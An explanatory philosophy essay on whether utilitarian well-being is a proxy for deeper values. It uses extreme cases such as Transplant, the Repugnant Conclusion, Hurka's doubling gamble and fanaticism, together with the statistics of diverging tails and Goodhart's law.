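# Is utilitarianism a proxy for deeper values? The argument from extreme cases

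## What utilitarianism claims, and what it would mean for it to be a proxy

Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, counting everyone equally. Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick gave the theory its classic form in Britain between the 1780s and the 1870s. In everyday matters, a utilitarian mostly recommends what other people recommend, such as keeping promises, telling the truth and helping those in need. But in extreme cases, the theory often has implications that many people find absurd. Extreme cases are real or imagined choices in which some quantity, such as the number of people affected, the size of a benefit or the agent's certainty about the result, lies far outside the range where people formed their moral judgements.

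Philosophers disagree about what follows. Some conclude that well-being is only a stand-in for deeper values, one that tracks them well enough in ordinary life but not in extreme cases. Others reply that this argument relies on the theory it is meant to challenge, or that common moral rules are the real stand-ins. Judging between these views requires knowing what utilitarians are committed to and what it would take for well-being to be a stand-in for anything.

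### Five claims in one theory

Well-being is whatever makes a person's life go well for that person. Bentham thought it consisted of pleasure and the absence of pain, while some later utilitarians have defined it as the satisfaction of desires. When utilitarians treat well-being as a quantity that adds up across people, they call it utility.

The theory looks simple, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* splits its classic version into eleven separate claims. Five carry most of the weight in arguments about extreme cases:

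- Outcomes alone decide whether an act is right. A lie that does no harm and spares someone grief is not wrong merely because it is a lie.
- Only well-being makes an outcome good. A forest that no creature will ever see or use again adds nothing to the value of the world.
- Well-being adds up. Sparing ten people an hour of pain does ten times as much good as sparing one person an hour of the same pain.
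- Everyone counts equally. A stranger's broken leg is as bad as a brother's, if it causes as much suffering.
- The agent must choose the best option. Someone who cures forty people, when the same money would have cured fifty, acts wrongly.

Consequentialism is the claim that outcomes alone decide whether an act is right. Its defenders usually understand "outcome" broadly. Bykvist (2010), in *Utilitarianism*, explains that it covers everything that would be the case if the agent performed the act, including the act itself. Otherwise we would judge an hour of torture only by its after-effects and ignore the suffering during that hour.

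To see how these claims combine, suppose one policy changes the well-being of three people by +6, +1 and −2, and another gives each of them +1. The totals are 5 and 3, so a utilitarian must choose the first policy, even though it leaves one person worse off. The slogan "the greatest happiness for the greatest number" is misleading, because the policy that utilitarians reject here benefits more people.

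Most pairs of these claims are logically independent, so a person can accept some and reject others. G. E. Moore, for instance, kept consequentialism but counted beauty and knowledge as good alongside pleasure. This complicates any argument from absurd results, because an absurd result discredits the claims as a set without showing which one is wrong. In a case known as Transplant, five hospital patients will each die without a new organ, and a sixth person, in for routine tests, is a match for all of them. A surgeon could kill the sixth person to save the five and be practically certain that nobody would find out. Five lives contain more well-being than one, so utilitarianism seems to require the operation, and most people find that abominable.

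One repair is to drop the claim that only well-being makes outcomes good, and to count one killing as worse than five ordinary deaths. But suppose the five are dying because someone tried to murder them. The surgeon would then prevent five killings by committing one, so the repaired theory still implies that the surgeon should operate. Most people still object, so for them some other claim must be wrong, perhaps that a surgeon should rank outcomes just as a bystander would.

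The argument that well-being is a proxy for deeper values targets only one part of utilitarianism, its account of what makes outcomes good. Someone could accept the argument and still be a consequentialist who promotes the deeper values, whatever they turn out to be.

### What makes an act right, and how to decide

A criterion of rightness is what makes an act right, whether or not anyone uses it to decide. A decision procedure is the method an agent uses to choose, such as a rule, a habit or a calculation. People sometimes object that nobody could live by utilitarianism because nobody could work out the effects of an act on everyone for all time. This objection confuses the two, and Bales (1971) argued in *Act-utilitarianism* that objections from practical difficulty fail for this reason. The classic utilitarians had already drawn the distinction. Bentham wrote that we should not expect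 people to go through his calculation before every moral judgement.

The distinction is familiar outside ethics. An investor judges success by total return, but the best way to get it may be to buy an index fund and stop picking stocks. Bykvist's example is someone hoping to find a soul mate, who will behave awkwardly and scare the other person away if they spend every date wondering whether this is the one. Similarly, a utilitarian can advise people to keep their promises without calculating, because people who calculate are likely to make serious mistakes. Two-level theories develop this advice into a full account of moral rules. Some critics reply that a standard nobody consults no longer matters. Utilitarians answer that people can still use it to choose between decision procedures and to revise them as circumstances change.

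Bykvist also contrasts a criterion of rightness with litmus paper. Litmus paper turns red in acid, so the colour is a good way to identify an acid, but it isn't what makes the substance an acid. A criterion of rightness has to state what makes an act right. A decision procedure can use indicators, and most useful ones do. So if well-being turned out to be only an indicator of rightness, it would have no place in the criterion, though it might still be a sensible thing to aim at on most days.

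The distinction also limits what each side can establish about Transplant. A utilitarian may rightly point out that real surgeons should never cut up a patient, since they could never be sure of secrecy or success, but this is a point about decision procedures. It doesn't answer the critic, who stipulates secrecy and success and asks what would be right in that case. A critic may show that a hospital full of calculating surgeons would terrify its patients, but utilitarians can agree, and want surgeons who think differently, without giving up their criterion.

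### Proxies, components and deeper values

A proxy matters only as an indicator of, or a means to, something else, and one can change without the other. A component is one of several things that matter in themselves, so a change in it matters even when the others stay the same. A deeper value explains why something else matters and takes priority over it when the two conflict.

One way to look for deeper values is to keep asking why something is good. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*, helping people in need is good because it is good for people to have what they need, and that is good perhaps because it brings them pleasure. Eventually someone has to answer that a thing is just good, and the earlier things in the chain get their goodness from it. The weakness of this method is that people stop in different places. A hedonist, who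 thinks only pleasure is good in itself, will stop at pleasure, while a critic may want to ask why pleasure is good.

A better test is to hold the supposed deeper value fixed, vary only the suspected proxy, and ask whether the change still matters. If it never matters, the suspected proxy really is one, and otherwise it is at least a component of what we value.

Exam marks are a proxy for learning. Suppose two students know equally much chemistry, but the examiner adds up one student's marks wrongly and gives her 12 too many. She is no better educated as a result. The extra marks may win her a university place, but that is a separate benefit, so a fair comparison has to hold it fixed too. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* traces such gaps between marks and learning to practical limits: a standardised test has room for only so many questions,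 so it can only sample what a student knows. When marks and learning conflict, we judge by learning. If a student got high marks by memorising a leaked paper, nobody would say that her teachers had succeeded.

Friendship and health, by contrast, are both components of a good life. A woman's life gets worse if her closest friend stops speaking to her, even if her health stays the same, and it gets worse if she develops arthritis, even if her friendships don't change. Friends may help to keep her well, and good health makes it easier to see them, but that doesn't make either one a mere sign of the other. The philosopher William Frankena included both in his long list of things that are good in themselves.

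Moore had earlier proposed a similar test, in which we imagine a thing existing entirely alone and ask whether its existence would be good. He also found it absurd that a world containing only pleasure could be better than a world with slightly less pleasure but also knowledge, love and beauty. Someone who agrees with Moore has learned only that pleasure is not the only good, and it could still be one of several. To show that pleasure is a proxy, Moore would have had to show that extra pleasure makes the world no better when knowledge, love and beauty are held fixed. An argument from an extreme case can easily fall short of this and show only that well-being is not the only good. That would refute utilitarianism, which says that only well-being makes outcomes good, but it would not show that well-being is a proxy.

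The hold-fixed test is limited because values may interact. *The Significance of Value Additivity* gives the example of a knife and fork, which are very useful together but of limited use apart. Someone who tested forks in a kitchen without knives might conclude that forks hardly matter. A negative result in one setting is therefore weak evidence, and a careful tester would repeat the test with more of the deeper value present, and with less. A positive result is stronger evidence. If well-being were purely a proxy for fairness, then with fairness fixed, no change in well-being could matter in any setting. A single clear exception would refute the claim, provided that nothing else of value had changed.

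Exceptions of this kind are easy to find, such as a hermit who has a toothache for a week. Nobody has treated him unfairly, he has broken no promise, and he knows as much as he did before. The pain still made his week worse, and hardly anyone would say that this does not matter. It is therefore implausible that an individual's well-being is a proxy for values like fairness, promise-keeping and knowledge. Utility, the total well-being across people, is a more plausible proxy. A critic can care about the hermit's pain for its own sake and still suspect that the total is only a rough index of what matters when many lives are at stake.

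### Two rival hypotheses

Two hypotheses compete to explain why utilitarians and common morality agree so often and then part company.

Under the utility-as-proxy hypothesis, total well-being is a proxy for other values, and utilitarian advice is wrong when increasing the total doesn't serve those values. Under the rules-as-proxy hypothesis, utility is what matters, and common moral rules, such as those against killing and promise-breaking, are proxies for it that work well in familiar conditions but fail in unusual ones.

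Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even if they have good consequences. In *Is Deontology a Heuristic?*, Sunstein (2013) suggested that their judgements may be a mental shortcut for a proper assessment of consequences. Protecting free speech, for example, usually has good consequences, so a person who defends it on principle will usually reach the same answer as one who weighs the results. This suggestion is closely related to the rules-as-proxy hypothesis but slightly broader, since a consequentialist need not think that well-being is the only thing that makes consequences good.

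The two hypotheses do not exhaust the options. Well-being and promise-keeping could both be components, with neither standing in for the other.

Everyday cases cannot settle the matter. Suppose a woman has promised to meet a friend for lunch, and when the time comes she would slightly rather stay at home. Everyone agrees that she should go. A utilitarian will say that the friend would be annoyed and would trust her less in future. On the classic view, these effects would make it wrong to stay at home, and the promise itself has no weight. A deontologist will say that she gave her word. In Bykvist's version of the case, she sees a traffic accident on her way, and the victim needs her to call an ambulance and wait until it comes. Everyone agrees that she should miss the lunch, but the utilitarian and the deontologist again disagree about why.

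The same point can be put in terms of probability. A piece of evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses according to how strongly each one predicts it:

new odds = old odds × P(judgement | utility is the proxy) ÷ P(judgement | rules are the proxy)

If both hypotheses make it 99% likely that people will tell the woman to keep her lunch appointment, the ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.99, or 1, so the odds don't change, even after a thousand more cases like it.

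To learn anything, philosophers need cases where the verdicts differ, though these can be ordinary cases. W. D. Ross imagined one where breaking a promise would produce slightly more happiness than keeping it, and objected that a classic utilitarian would have to recommend breaking it. But the margin is so small that a little uncounted loss of trust would reverse the utilitarian verdict, and people who agree with Ross may be responding to that possibility. Extreme cases are attractive as evidence mainly because the difference in happiness can be too large for any modest side effect to cancel.

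Extreme cases are still less decisive than they look. Most people recoil from Transplant, but both hypotheses predict that reaction. If utility is the proxy, people are responding to a value that utility no longer tracks, whereas if rules are the proxy, they are still applying a rule against killing where it no longer serves its purpose.

The strength of the reaction doesn't settle the question either. Sunstein recalls an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a politically active woman called Linda. Most people judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould knew the right answer but reported that the wrong one still felt right. Elementary logic shows who is mistaken about Linda, but no such neutral check exists for Transplant,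 and Sunstein concludes that psychological findings alone can neither vindicate deontology nor refute it. Doing either takes a moral argument, which most philosophers would conduct by reflective equilibrium, adjusting judgements and principles to each other until they agree. The argument would have to include some independent reason to expect one of the two supposed proxies to fail in extreme conditions.

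## Why a good indicator can fail at the extremes

One possible reason comes from statistics. An indicator can track its target well across a whole population, yet the individuals who score highest on the indicator may not be the highest on the target. Gregory Lewis's *Why the tails come apart* (2014) gives everyday examples. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, and NBA players average about 6 feet 7 inches, but many thousands of American men are taller than that and don't play in the NBA. The tennis players with the fastest recorded serves were very good, but they weren't the best players of their time.

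If total well-being is an indicator of something deeper, it might fail in the same way, so that the outcomes with the most well-being are good but not the best. How serious this is for utilitarians depends on why the indicator and the target diverge. In Lewis's model they diverge only because other things matter too, and it is still sensible to maximise the indicator. The problem is much more serious if the relation between them stops holding.

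### Lewis's model

Suppose that an indicator and a target both follow the bell-shaped normal curve. Measure each in standard deviations from its average, so that 0 is average and only about one person in 30,000 scores above +4. The correlation between them, r, is 1 if they move in perfect step and 0 if neither gives any information about the other. For someone whose indicator value is u:

expected target = r × u

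spread around that expectation = √(1 − r²)

When r is between 0 and 1, the target's expected value is less extreme than the indicator's value. Lewis shows this with scatter plots, where two correlated variables form a cloud that is roughly a tilted ellipse. The end of an ellipse is rounded, so the point furthest to the right isn't the highest point.

To explain why, Lewis imagines a society in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent of each other. Someone four standard deviations above average in intelligence (+4) is probably close to average in conscientiousness. By his rough figures, people at +3 in intelligence are about fifty times as common, so one of them may well be at +2 in conscientiousness and end up richer.

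In his post, Lewis mistakenly uses R-squared, the square of the correlation r, in place of r. He writes that an R-squared of 0.5 turns +4 on the indicator into an expected +2 on the outcome. In his imaginary society, intelligence accounts for half the variation in wealth, so R-squared is 0.5 and r is √0.5, or about 0.71. Someone at +4 on intelligence therefore has an expected wealth of +2.83, not +2. A commenter on the forum version of *Why the tails come apart* pointed out the error, which doesn't affect the main argument.

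Even when an indicator correlates very strongly with its target, the option that scores highest on the indicator may not be the best on the target. Suppose the correlation r is 0.9, and compare one option that scores 4 standard deviations above the mean on the indicator with fifty that score 3. The single option has an expected target value of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. Each of the fifty has an expected value of only 2.7, with a standard deviation of 0.436. But the highest of fifty random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of the fifty should reach about 2.7 + 2.25 × 0.436 = 3.68, slightly more than 3.6. With r = 0.5, the gap is much larger. The single option has an expected value of 2, and the best of the fifty should reach about 1.5 + 2.25 × 0.866 = 3.45.

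The options at +3 do so well only because there are so many of them. As another commenter noted, if people at +4 were as common as people at +3, the best performer would probably be at +4.

### Why the top score is still the best bet

Lewis concludes that people should still choose the option with the highest score. One of the charities that a careful evaluator ranks below the top may well be the best, but the evaluator doesn't know which one, so "your best bet remains your estimate".

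In the example with r = 0.9, the option at +4 has about a 44% chance of being the best of all fifty-one, while each option at +3 has about a 1% chance. With r = 0.5, the chances are about 6% and just under 2%. In both cases the option at +4 is probably not the best, but it is more likely to be the best than any other option. The expected value of the target also rises by r for each extra unit of the indicator, however high the indicator already is. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa (2023) write that in the normal case the proxy is "inefficient, but it's not doomed".

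People can miss that the target keeps rising with the indicator because the correlation between them weakens at the top. If r is 0.9 in the whole population, it is only about 0.54 among the top 1% on the indicator and about 0.43 among the top one in ten thousand, but the average target value rises from 2.40 in the first group to 3.56 in the second. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this pattern benign and prove that, with normal variables, the correlation can approach zero as the group becomes more select while the expected value of the goal rises without limit. An indicator can therefore be worth maximising even when it is almost useless for telling excellent options apart.

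Lewis's model therefore gives no reason to stop maximising utility. Even if well-being is only an indicator of what matters, with a correlation of 0.9 or just 0.5, someone who knows only how much well-being each of two outcomes contains should still choose the one with more.

The words "and nothing else" are important because further information can change which bet is best. A basketball scout who knows only two men's heights should bet on the taller one, but not after seeing that the taller man wears leg braces. In Transplant, the critic tells us both that one outcome contains more well-being and that a surgeon kills a patient to bring it about. A person who thinks that killing matters in itself can take this into account. We can't use Lewis's model to determine whether killing does matter in itself.

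### Goodhart's law and changes in the relation

Goodhart's law describes how indicators fail when people rely on them. Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, remarked that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The name now also covers the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's better-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

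*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms behind the law. Someone may tamper with the measure, as when a teacher alters the marks, or other people may game it. In a story about colonial India, the British offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. Neither mechanism is needed for an indicator to fail in a philosopher's imagined case, where the amounts of well-being are given in the description.

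Manheim and Garrabrant also count Lewis's effect as a variant of the law, since anyone who selects for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* (2019) disputes this. The figures above give the objection some support, because in Lewis's model the relationship does not collapse at the extremes, and an extra unit of the indicator is worth as much at +4 as at 0.

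The outcome can be worse if the errors don't follow a normal curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat a measure as the true goal plus an error, and prove that the result depends on how common very large errors are. With normal errors, the correlation between the measure and the goal weakens extremely slowly among the highest scores. If huge errors are common enough, the correlation turns negative there, and further selection does harm. Thomas and Kwa describe a milder failure, in which extreme selection does no better than choosing at random.

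Imagine a school that marks pupils out of 100. The marks are accurate to within a few points, except that one time in a thousand a clerk types in a random number between 0 and 999. It makes sense to prefer a pupil with 80 to one with 60. But every mark above 100 is a typing error, and the pupils who get those marks know no more on average than anyone else.

This is a serious warning for anyone who estimates utility, because a forecast of astronomical benefits may reflect error more than real benefits. But it doesn't bear directly on whether utility itself is a proxy. When a critic stipulates how much well-being an outcome contains, there is no estimate to get wrong. And if well-being leaves out something that matters, the omission is unlikely to behave like random error. Thomas and Kwa accept that goals and errors aren't independent in real life.

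The more relevant mechanism is what Manheim and Garrabrant call a change in regime, where an indicator relates to its target in one way in the familiar range and in another way outside it. Wind speed, for instance, varies with height according to one pattern near the ground and another above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of their work, *New paper* (2018), gives the example of Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres. A formula fitted to ordinary men would predict that he had extraordinary talent at basketball, but his height came from a disorder of the pituitary gland, and he needed leg braces to walk. Lewis had considered such explanations under the heading "Too much of a good thing?" He guessed that these hidden trade-offs were common, but doubted that they explained every case of diverging tails.

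A numerical model shows how this could happen to utility. Let W be well-being and D some other good, such as fairness, and suppose that the value of an outcome is W + D. W and D are equal up to 10 units each, so they rise together. Beyond that point, each further unit of W reduces D by two units. The total value is 20 when W is 10. When W is 12, D has fallen to 6 and the total is 18. When W is 15, D has fallen to 0 and the total is 15.

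In this model the best policy is to stop at W = 10, because every further increase in W makes things worse. Yet across the ordinary range, from 0 to 10, the correlation between W and total value is 1, which in Lewis's model would rule out any divergence. A perfect correlation in ordinary cases therefore doesn't guarantee that the relation will stay the same beyond them.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a reason to expect turning points like this one. It builds on a 2020 model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in which the true value of a state of the world depends on many features, the proxy covers only some of them, and resources are limited. Suppose the proxy covers happiness but not beauty. Both can increase while there are resources to spare, but after that, more of one means less of the other. Someone who cares only about happiness will then keep taking resources from beauty,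 because the loss doesn't affect the proxy. Eventually, every feature the proxy omits falls to its lowest possible level.

In Neth's example, happiness and beauty matter equally, and each takes steeply more resources to increase as it grows. The best achievable combination is about 3.32 units of each, with a total value of 6.64. Maximising happiness alone gives 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. That lowers the total from 6 to 4.25 for people who began with 3 units of each, but raises it slightly, from 4 to 4.25, for people who began with 2 of each. Maximising a proxy can therefore fall far short of the best outcome and still be better than doing nothing.

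Neth therefore looks for the conditions under which maximising a proxy makes things worse than they are now. He shows that this eventually happens if the proxy omits some feature that is now above its minimum, and every attainable world with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. If fairness is such a feature, then maximising well-being without regard to fairness will eventually do harm. The result covers only where maximising ends up, so we can't use it to predict how soon the harm begins.

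Utilitarians can accept this mathematics and reply that no omitted feature satisfies the condition. On their view, any misery in a world without fairness already counts against it in the total of well-being, and if such a world would contain more well-being than ours, it would be better. The dispute is therefore over whether anything besides well-being matters enough for Neth's theorem to apply.

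### Theories that fit the same cases

In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, Scott Alexander (2018) applies Lewis's idea to moral theories, beginning with happiness. When researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Scandinavian countries rank highest. When they ask about positive emotions, Latin American countries do. Australia does well on low rates of depression, and African countries rank highest on how meaningful people find their lives.

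Alexander suggests that this happens because of how people learn the word "happiness". A child hears that a millionaire with a loving family is happy and that a prisoner in chronic pain is sad. Such examples fit several ideas of happiness equally well. One child may think of happiness mainly as satisfaction with life and another mainly as positive emotion, and they could agree about 99.9% of cases without noticing the difference. They would disagree only about unusual comparisons, such as whether Finland or Costa Rica is happier.

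Alexander thinks people learn morality from familiar cases, such as that stealing from the poor is wrong and giving to charity is good. Utilitarians, religious believers and deontologists all agree on these cases, because nobody would take seriously a theory that got them wrong. But taken to the limit, the theories have nothing in common. Alexander caricatures the utilitarian ideal as a universe full of rats on heroin, and the religious ideal as people singing hymns forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

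Ordinary cases underdetermine moral theory because, like the promised lunch, they fit more than one theory. The W and D model makes this precise. The table gives the value of four outcomes according to three theories. In the last two outcomes, people increase W from 10 to 15. Each extra unit of W lowers D by half a unit in the first of these and by two units in the second.

| Outcome | W alone matters | W and D both matter | D alone matters |
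|---|---|---|---|
| W = 5, D = 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| W = 10, D = 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| W = 15, D = 7.5 | 15 | 22.5 | 7.5 |
| W = 15, D = 0 | 15 | 15 | 0 |

As long as W and D rise together, the three theories rank every pair of outcomes in the same order, so no number of such cases could distinguish them. They disagree when one good rises and the other falls. Compared with 10 units of each, both of the last two outcomes are better if only W matters and worse if only D matters. If both matter, the trade that loses only a little D is an improvement, but the one that loses a lot is not.

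Critics of utilitarianism usually describe trades that bring a large gain in well-being and a disaster in every other respect. People who reject such a trade have a reason to deny that well-being alone matters. But their judgement, like Moore's verdict on a world of pure pleasure, doesn't show whether well-being is part of what matters or only a proxy for it. A trade that brought the same gain with only a small loss in other respects would be a better test, since only someone who thinks well-being is a proxy should refuse it.

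The model overstates how closely goods rise and fall together in ordinary life. The hermit's toothache already counts against the theory that D alone matters. Ordinary cases therefore do narrow the range of plausible theories. The questions they leave open are mostly about weights, such as how much fairness matters compared with a gain in well-being far larger than anyone has ever had to consider.

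### From the ellipse to the transit map

Alexander himself doubts that Lewis's ellipse fits morality. The person with the strongest grip in a group still has a strong arm. But Alexander says that from a religious point of view, a universe of matter in constant euphoria would be "abominable" rather than second-best.

He proposes the rail map of the San Francisco Bay Area instead. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland several lines share a route, so a passenger can board any train. Past West Oakland, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Ordinary life corresponds to the shared stretch. Many people have learned to follow all the lines at once, and when the lines divide, every destination looks wrong to them. Alexander gives the example of creating and destroying people. While both are difficult, he thinks, utilitarianism works well enough.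 If they were easy, a utilitarian would have to choose between filling the world with people and preventing births, and he finds both repellent. (The best-known case of this type is the Repugnant Conclusion, on which an enormous population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives.)

Alexander's change of metaphor matters more than his light tone suggests. On the ellipse, someone with a slightly wrong theory loses a little and should keep going, whereas on the map, a passenger on the wrong line gets further from the destination at every stop after West Oakland, and a smooth trip up to that point is no evidence about what comes next. Like the W and D model, the map depicts a relation that changes, which is what critics of utilitarianism need. Lewis's statistics can't show that well-being and the rest of what matters diverge in this way, so someone has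 to argue for that separately and say roughly where it happens.

### What the analogy assumes

In each of these models, we can check the target separately from the indicator. We can find out how good a tall man is at basketball by watching him play, and we can check a pupil's marks by asking her more questions. But for how good an outcome is, we have only people's judgements, and in extreme cases the reliability of those judgements is part of the dispute. So when a critic suggests that utility correlates strongly with what matters, "correlates" is a metaphor, because nobody has measured a correlation and there is no agreed population of outcomes from which to calculate one.

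A utilitarian will also reply that well-being is all that makes an outcome good. If so, r is exactly 1, the spread is 0, and the outcome with the most well-being is always the best one. Lewis's explanation starts from the observation that a correlation below 1 "implies that other things matter", but utilitarians deny that anything else matters to the goodness of outcomes. The statistics can't establish that other things matter, because that is an assumption of the model.

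The critic can still use the analogy as a defence. A utilitarian might ask how total well-being could match our judgements so well in so many ordinary cases if it weren't what we cared about. The W and D model shows that even perfect agreement in the ordinary range is compatible with complete failure outside it. This removes an argument for utilitarianism but doesn't refute the theory.

The other side can use the same defence. Lewis notes that his effect is symmetrical, since the best basketball players aren't the tallest, and vice versa. The shape of an ellipse doesn't show which variable is the indicator and which is the target, so the effect fits the rules-as-proxy hypothesis just as well.

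Critics also choose their cases, and a scout who looked only for tall men in leg braces would learn little about how often height misleads. But one very tall man who can't play well, such as Robert Wadlow, is enough to refute the claim that height is all that matters in basketball. In the same way, a single genuine counterexample would refute utilitarianism as a criterion of rightness, even if utility were an excellent guide in nearly every case anyone will ever face.

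Alexander's own account gives another reason to doubt that there is a deeper value for utility to stand in for. If the child's examples never settled whether happiness was satisfaction or positive emotion, then perhaps she didn't really mean either one. Similarly, our shared moral judgements may not determine what is right in very strange conditions. One reader objected that a person with no underlying moral standard would be indifferent to the strange outcomes, not horrified by them. Another replied that the horror might be only an immediate reaction, and that after careful reflection the same person might reach no verdict at all.

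Alexander says this is a problem only for "ethical subjectivists like myself", who take morality to depend on our own conception of it. He thinks people who believe that moral facts hold independently of our conceptions can just do what is actually ethical. But they face the problem too. Even if there is a correct answer, they still have to work out which moral theory gives it, and most of their evidence comes from ordinary cases, where the theories agree.

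Neth's conditions suggest that the critic needs to say fairly little about the target. To show that maximising well-being would eventually do harm, it is enough that some worlds, including those to which maximising leads, are worse than the present one. This doesn't require an exact measure of value, or even a complete ranking of outcomes. The critic does have to describe a world that contains more well-being than ours and give us good reason to believe that it is worse.

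## How adding up small amounts produces extreme conclusions

Philosophers who try to describe a world that contains more well-being than ours but is worse usually use the same method. They take two options, one obviously better than the other, and add tiny amounts of utility to the worse one until its total exceeds the other's. A utilitarian must then prefer that option, though it still looks worse to most people. *The train to crazy town*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the tiny amounts can belong to different people, to different moments in time or to small changes in probability.

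Adding up small amounts explains many of the extreme cases in which the numbers grow without limit, but not every counterexample to utilitarianism depends on it. In Transplant, for example, the amounts are whole lives, and five outweigh one.

### The Repugnant Conclusion

The most famous conclusion reached by adding up small amounts is the Repugnant Conclusion, which the philosopher Derek Parfit presented in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* explains that in his version, the smaller population has at least ten billion people with excellent lives, and the larger one has enough people with barely worthwhile lives to count as better.

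Suppose that each of the ten billion people has a well-being of 100, where 0 marks the point at which a life stops being worth living. Their total is 10¹⁰ × 100 = 10¹². In the larger population, everyone has a well-being of 0.01, so it takes a hundred trillion people (10¹⁴) to match the first total and one more to exceed it. Even if each person's well-being were only 0.0001, a large enough population would still have the greater total, though it would need more than 10¹⁶ people. In *Totalism without Repugnance*, Nebel (2022) traces this to the property of the real numbers that enough copies of any positive number, however small, add up to more than any other number, however large. Parfit compared the larger population to a vast heap of milk bottles, each containing a single drop, which together can hold more milk than a few full bottles.

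The people in the larger population don't suffer, but they have almost nothing to enjoy. Parfit imagined lives of "muzak and potatoes". In *What Do We Learn from the Repugnant Conclusion?*, the economist Cowen (1996) warns against picturing these people in modest suburban houses, since each feels very little joy in an entire lifetime. It is also irrelevant that the Earth could never hold so many people, because the question is whether such a world would be better if it existed.

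Ranking populations by average well-being is an obvious fix, but it also has an extreme implication. The ten billion then rank higher, with an average of 100 against 0.01. But suppose one population is a single person who is tortured throughout life, at −100, and another is a million people at −99. The second has the higher average, so the revised theory implies that it is better, even though it contains a million tormented people instead of one.

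Parfit also found that the Repugnant Conclusion follows from premises much weaker than utilitarianism. Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) gives a short version of the argument that uses three worlds.

| World | Who lives there | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| A+ | The same 1 million at 101, and 99 million others at 1 | 200 million | 2 |
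| Z | The same 100 million people as in A+, all at 3 | 300 million | 3 |

A+ seems better than A, because everyone in A gains a little and the extra people have lives worth living. Z seems better than A+, because the same people have higher total and average well-being, and it is shared equally. If Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A. Huemer can make the lives in Z as poor as he likes, provided that Z has enough people.

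Huemer accepts the conclusion, partly because he thinks people misjudge numbers too large to picture, while Parfit treated the argument as a paradox. A critic who gives up utilitarianism still has to say which step of the argument fails. She can reply that Huemer compares the worlds only "with respect to utility", setting aside justice, freedom and knowledge, and that Z is worse overall if it has less of these. But she then has to explain how these goods can outweigh the well-being in Z, however many people it contains.

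### Long lives and uncomfortable chairs

Comparing existence with non-existence is strange in its own right and might be the source of the trouble, so Cowen constructed cases that don't involve it. In Methuselah's Paradox, a single person can have either 200 years of ecstatic and profound life or a much longer life in which each year is barely worth living. If each year of the short life contains 100 units, its total is 20,000, which a long life at 0.01 units a year exceeds after two million years.

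In 1927, the Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart discussed a similar choice between a million excellent years and an "oyster-like" life with very little consciousness and slightly more pleasure than pain. He thought the oyster-like life would be better if it lasted long enough, and predicted others would find this repugnant.

In the Paradox of the Chairs, everyone in a very large population is already happy, so no one's life is barely worth living. A windfall can either make twenty million of them fantastically happy or make everybody's chair slightly more comfortable. If each of the twenty million would gain 1,000 units, their total gain is 2 × 10¹⁰. If a better chair is worth 0.001 units to each person, the chairs produce a larger total gain once the population exceeds twenty trillion.

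In Prometheus's Paradox the amounts are negative. Prometheus faces two hundred million years of torture, and we can prevent either that or a slight discomfort in everyone's chair. If a year of torture is worth −1,000 and each person's discomfort −0.001, a utilitarian should prevent the discomfort if it affects more than 200 trillion people.

These variants make it unattractive to repair utilitarianism one case at a time. A theorist could give less weight to creating new people, but that wouldn't help with Methuselah and Prometheus, who already exist. Giving less weight to very poor lives wouldn't help with the chairs, because everyone who sits in them has a good life.

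### Hurka's gamble

Utilitarianism, as defined so far, ranks outcomes. To apply it to choices under risk, utilitarians usually add expected value theory. Under this theory, an agent should multiply the value of each possible outcome of an option by its probability, add up the results and choose the option with the highest sum.

The philosopher Thomas Hurka devised a gamble that turns this rule into an extreme case. In the version quoted in *The train to crazy town*, a button has a 51% chance of doubling all the utility in existence and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Pressing it once multiplies expected utility by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, a gain of 2%. If the world survives, the same calculation favours pressing again. After ten rounds:

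chance of survival = 0.51¹⁰ ≈ 0.0012, or 0.12%

utility if the world survives = 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the original

expected utility = 0.0012 × 1,024 ≈ 1.22 times the original

So ten presses have an expected value 22% higher than none, although the world ends in about 839 cases out of 840. After a hundred presses, the expected value is more than 7 times what it was at the start, but all of it comes from the one outcome in which the world survives, which has a probability of about 6 in 10³⁰.

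Pressing once more always raises the expected value, so no number of presses is best. But someone who keeps pressing for that reason is certain to destroy the world eventually, which is the worst possible result.

The gamble is a problem for utilitarianism combined with expected value theory, and a utilitarian could respond by replacing expected value theory with another rule for handling risk. The next question is whether any other rule does better.

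### Fanaticism

Fanaticism is the preference for a tiny chance of an enormous good over a certain, large but finite good. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2022) illustrates it with a choice between two charities. A donation of $2,000 to the first will certainly save one person from malaria. The second does speculative research on how to run minds on an exotic form of matter in the far future. The same donation to the second has a tiny chance, perhaps 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, of making the research succeed and creating a vast number of blissful lives. If success would create more than 10¹⁰⁰ lives, the research has the higher expected value, even though the donor who chooses it will almost certainly let someone die without creating any lives.

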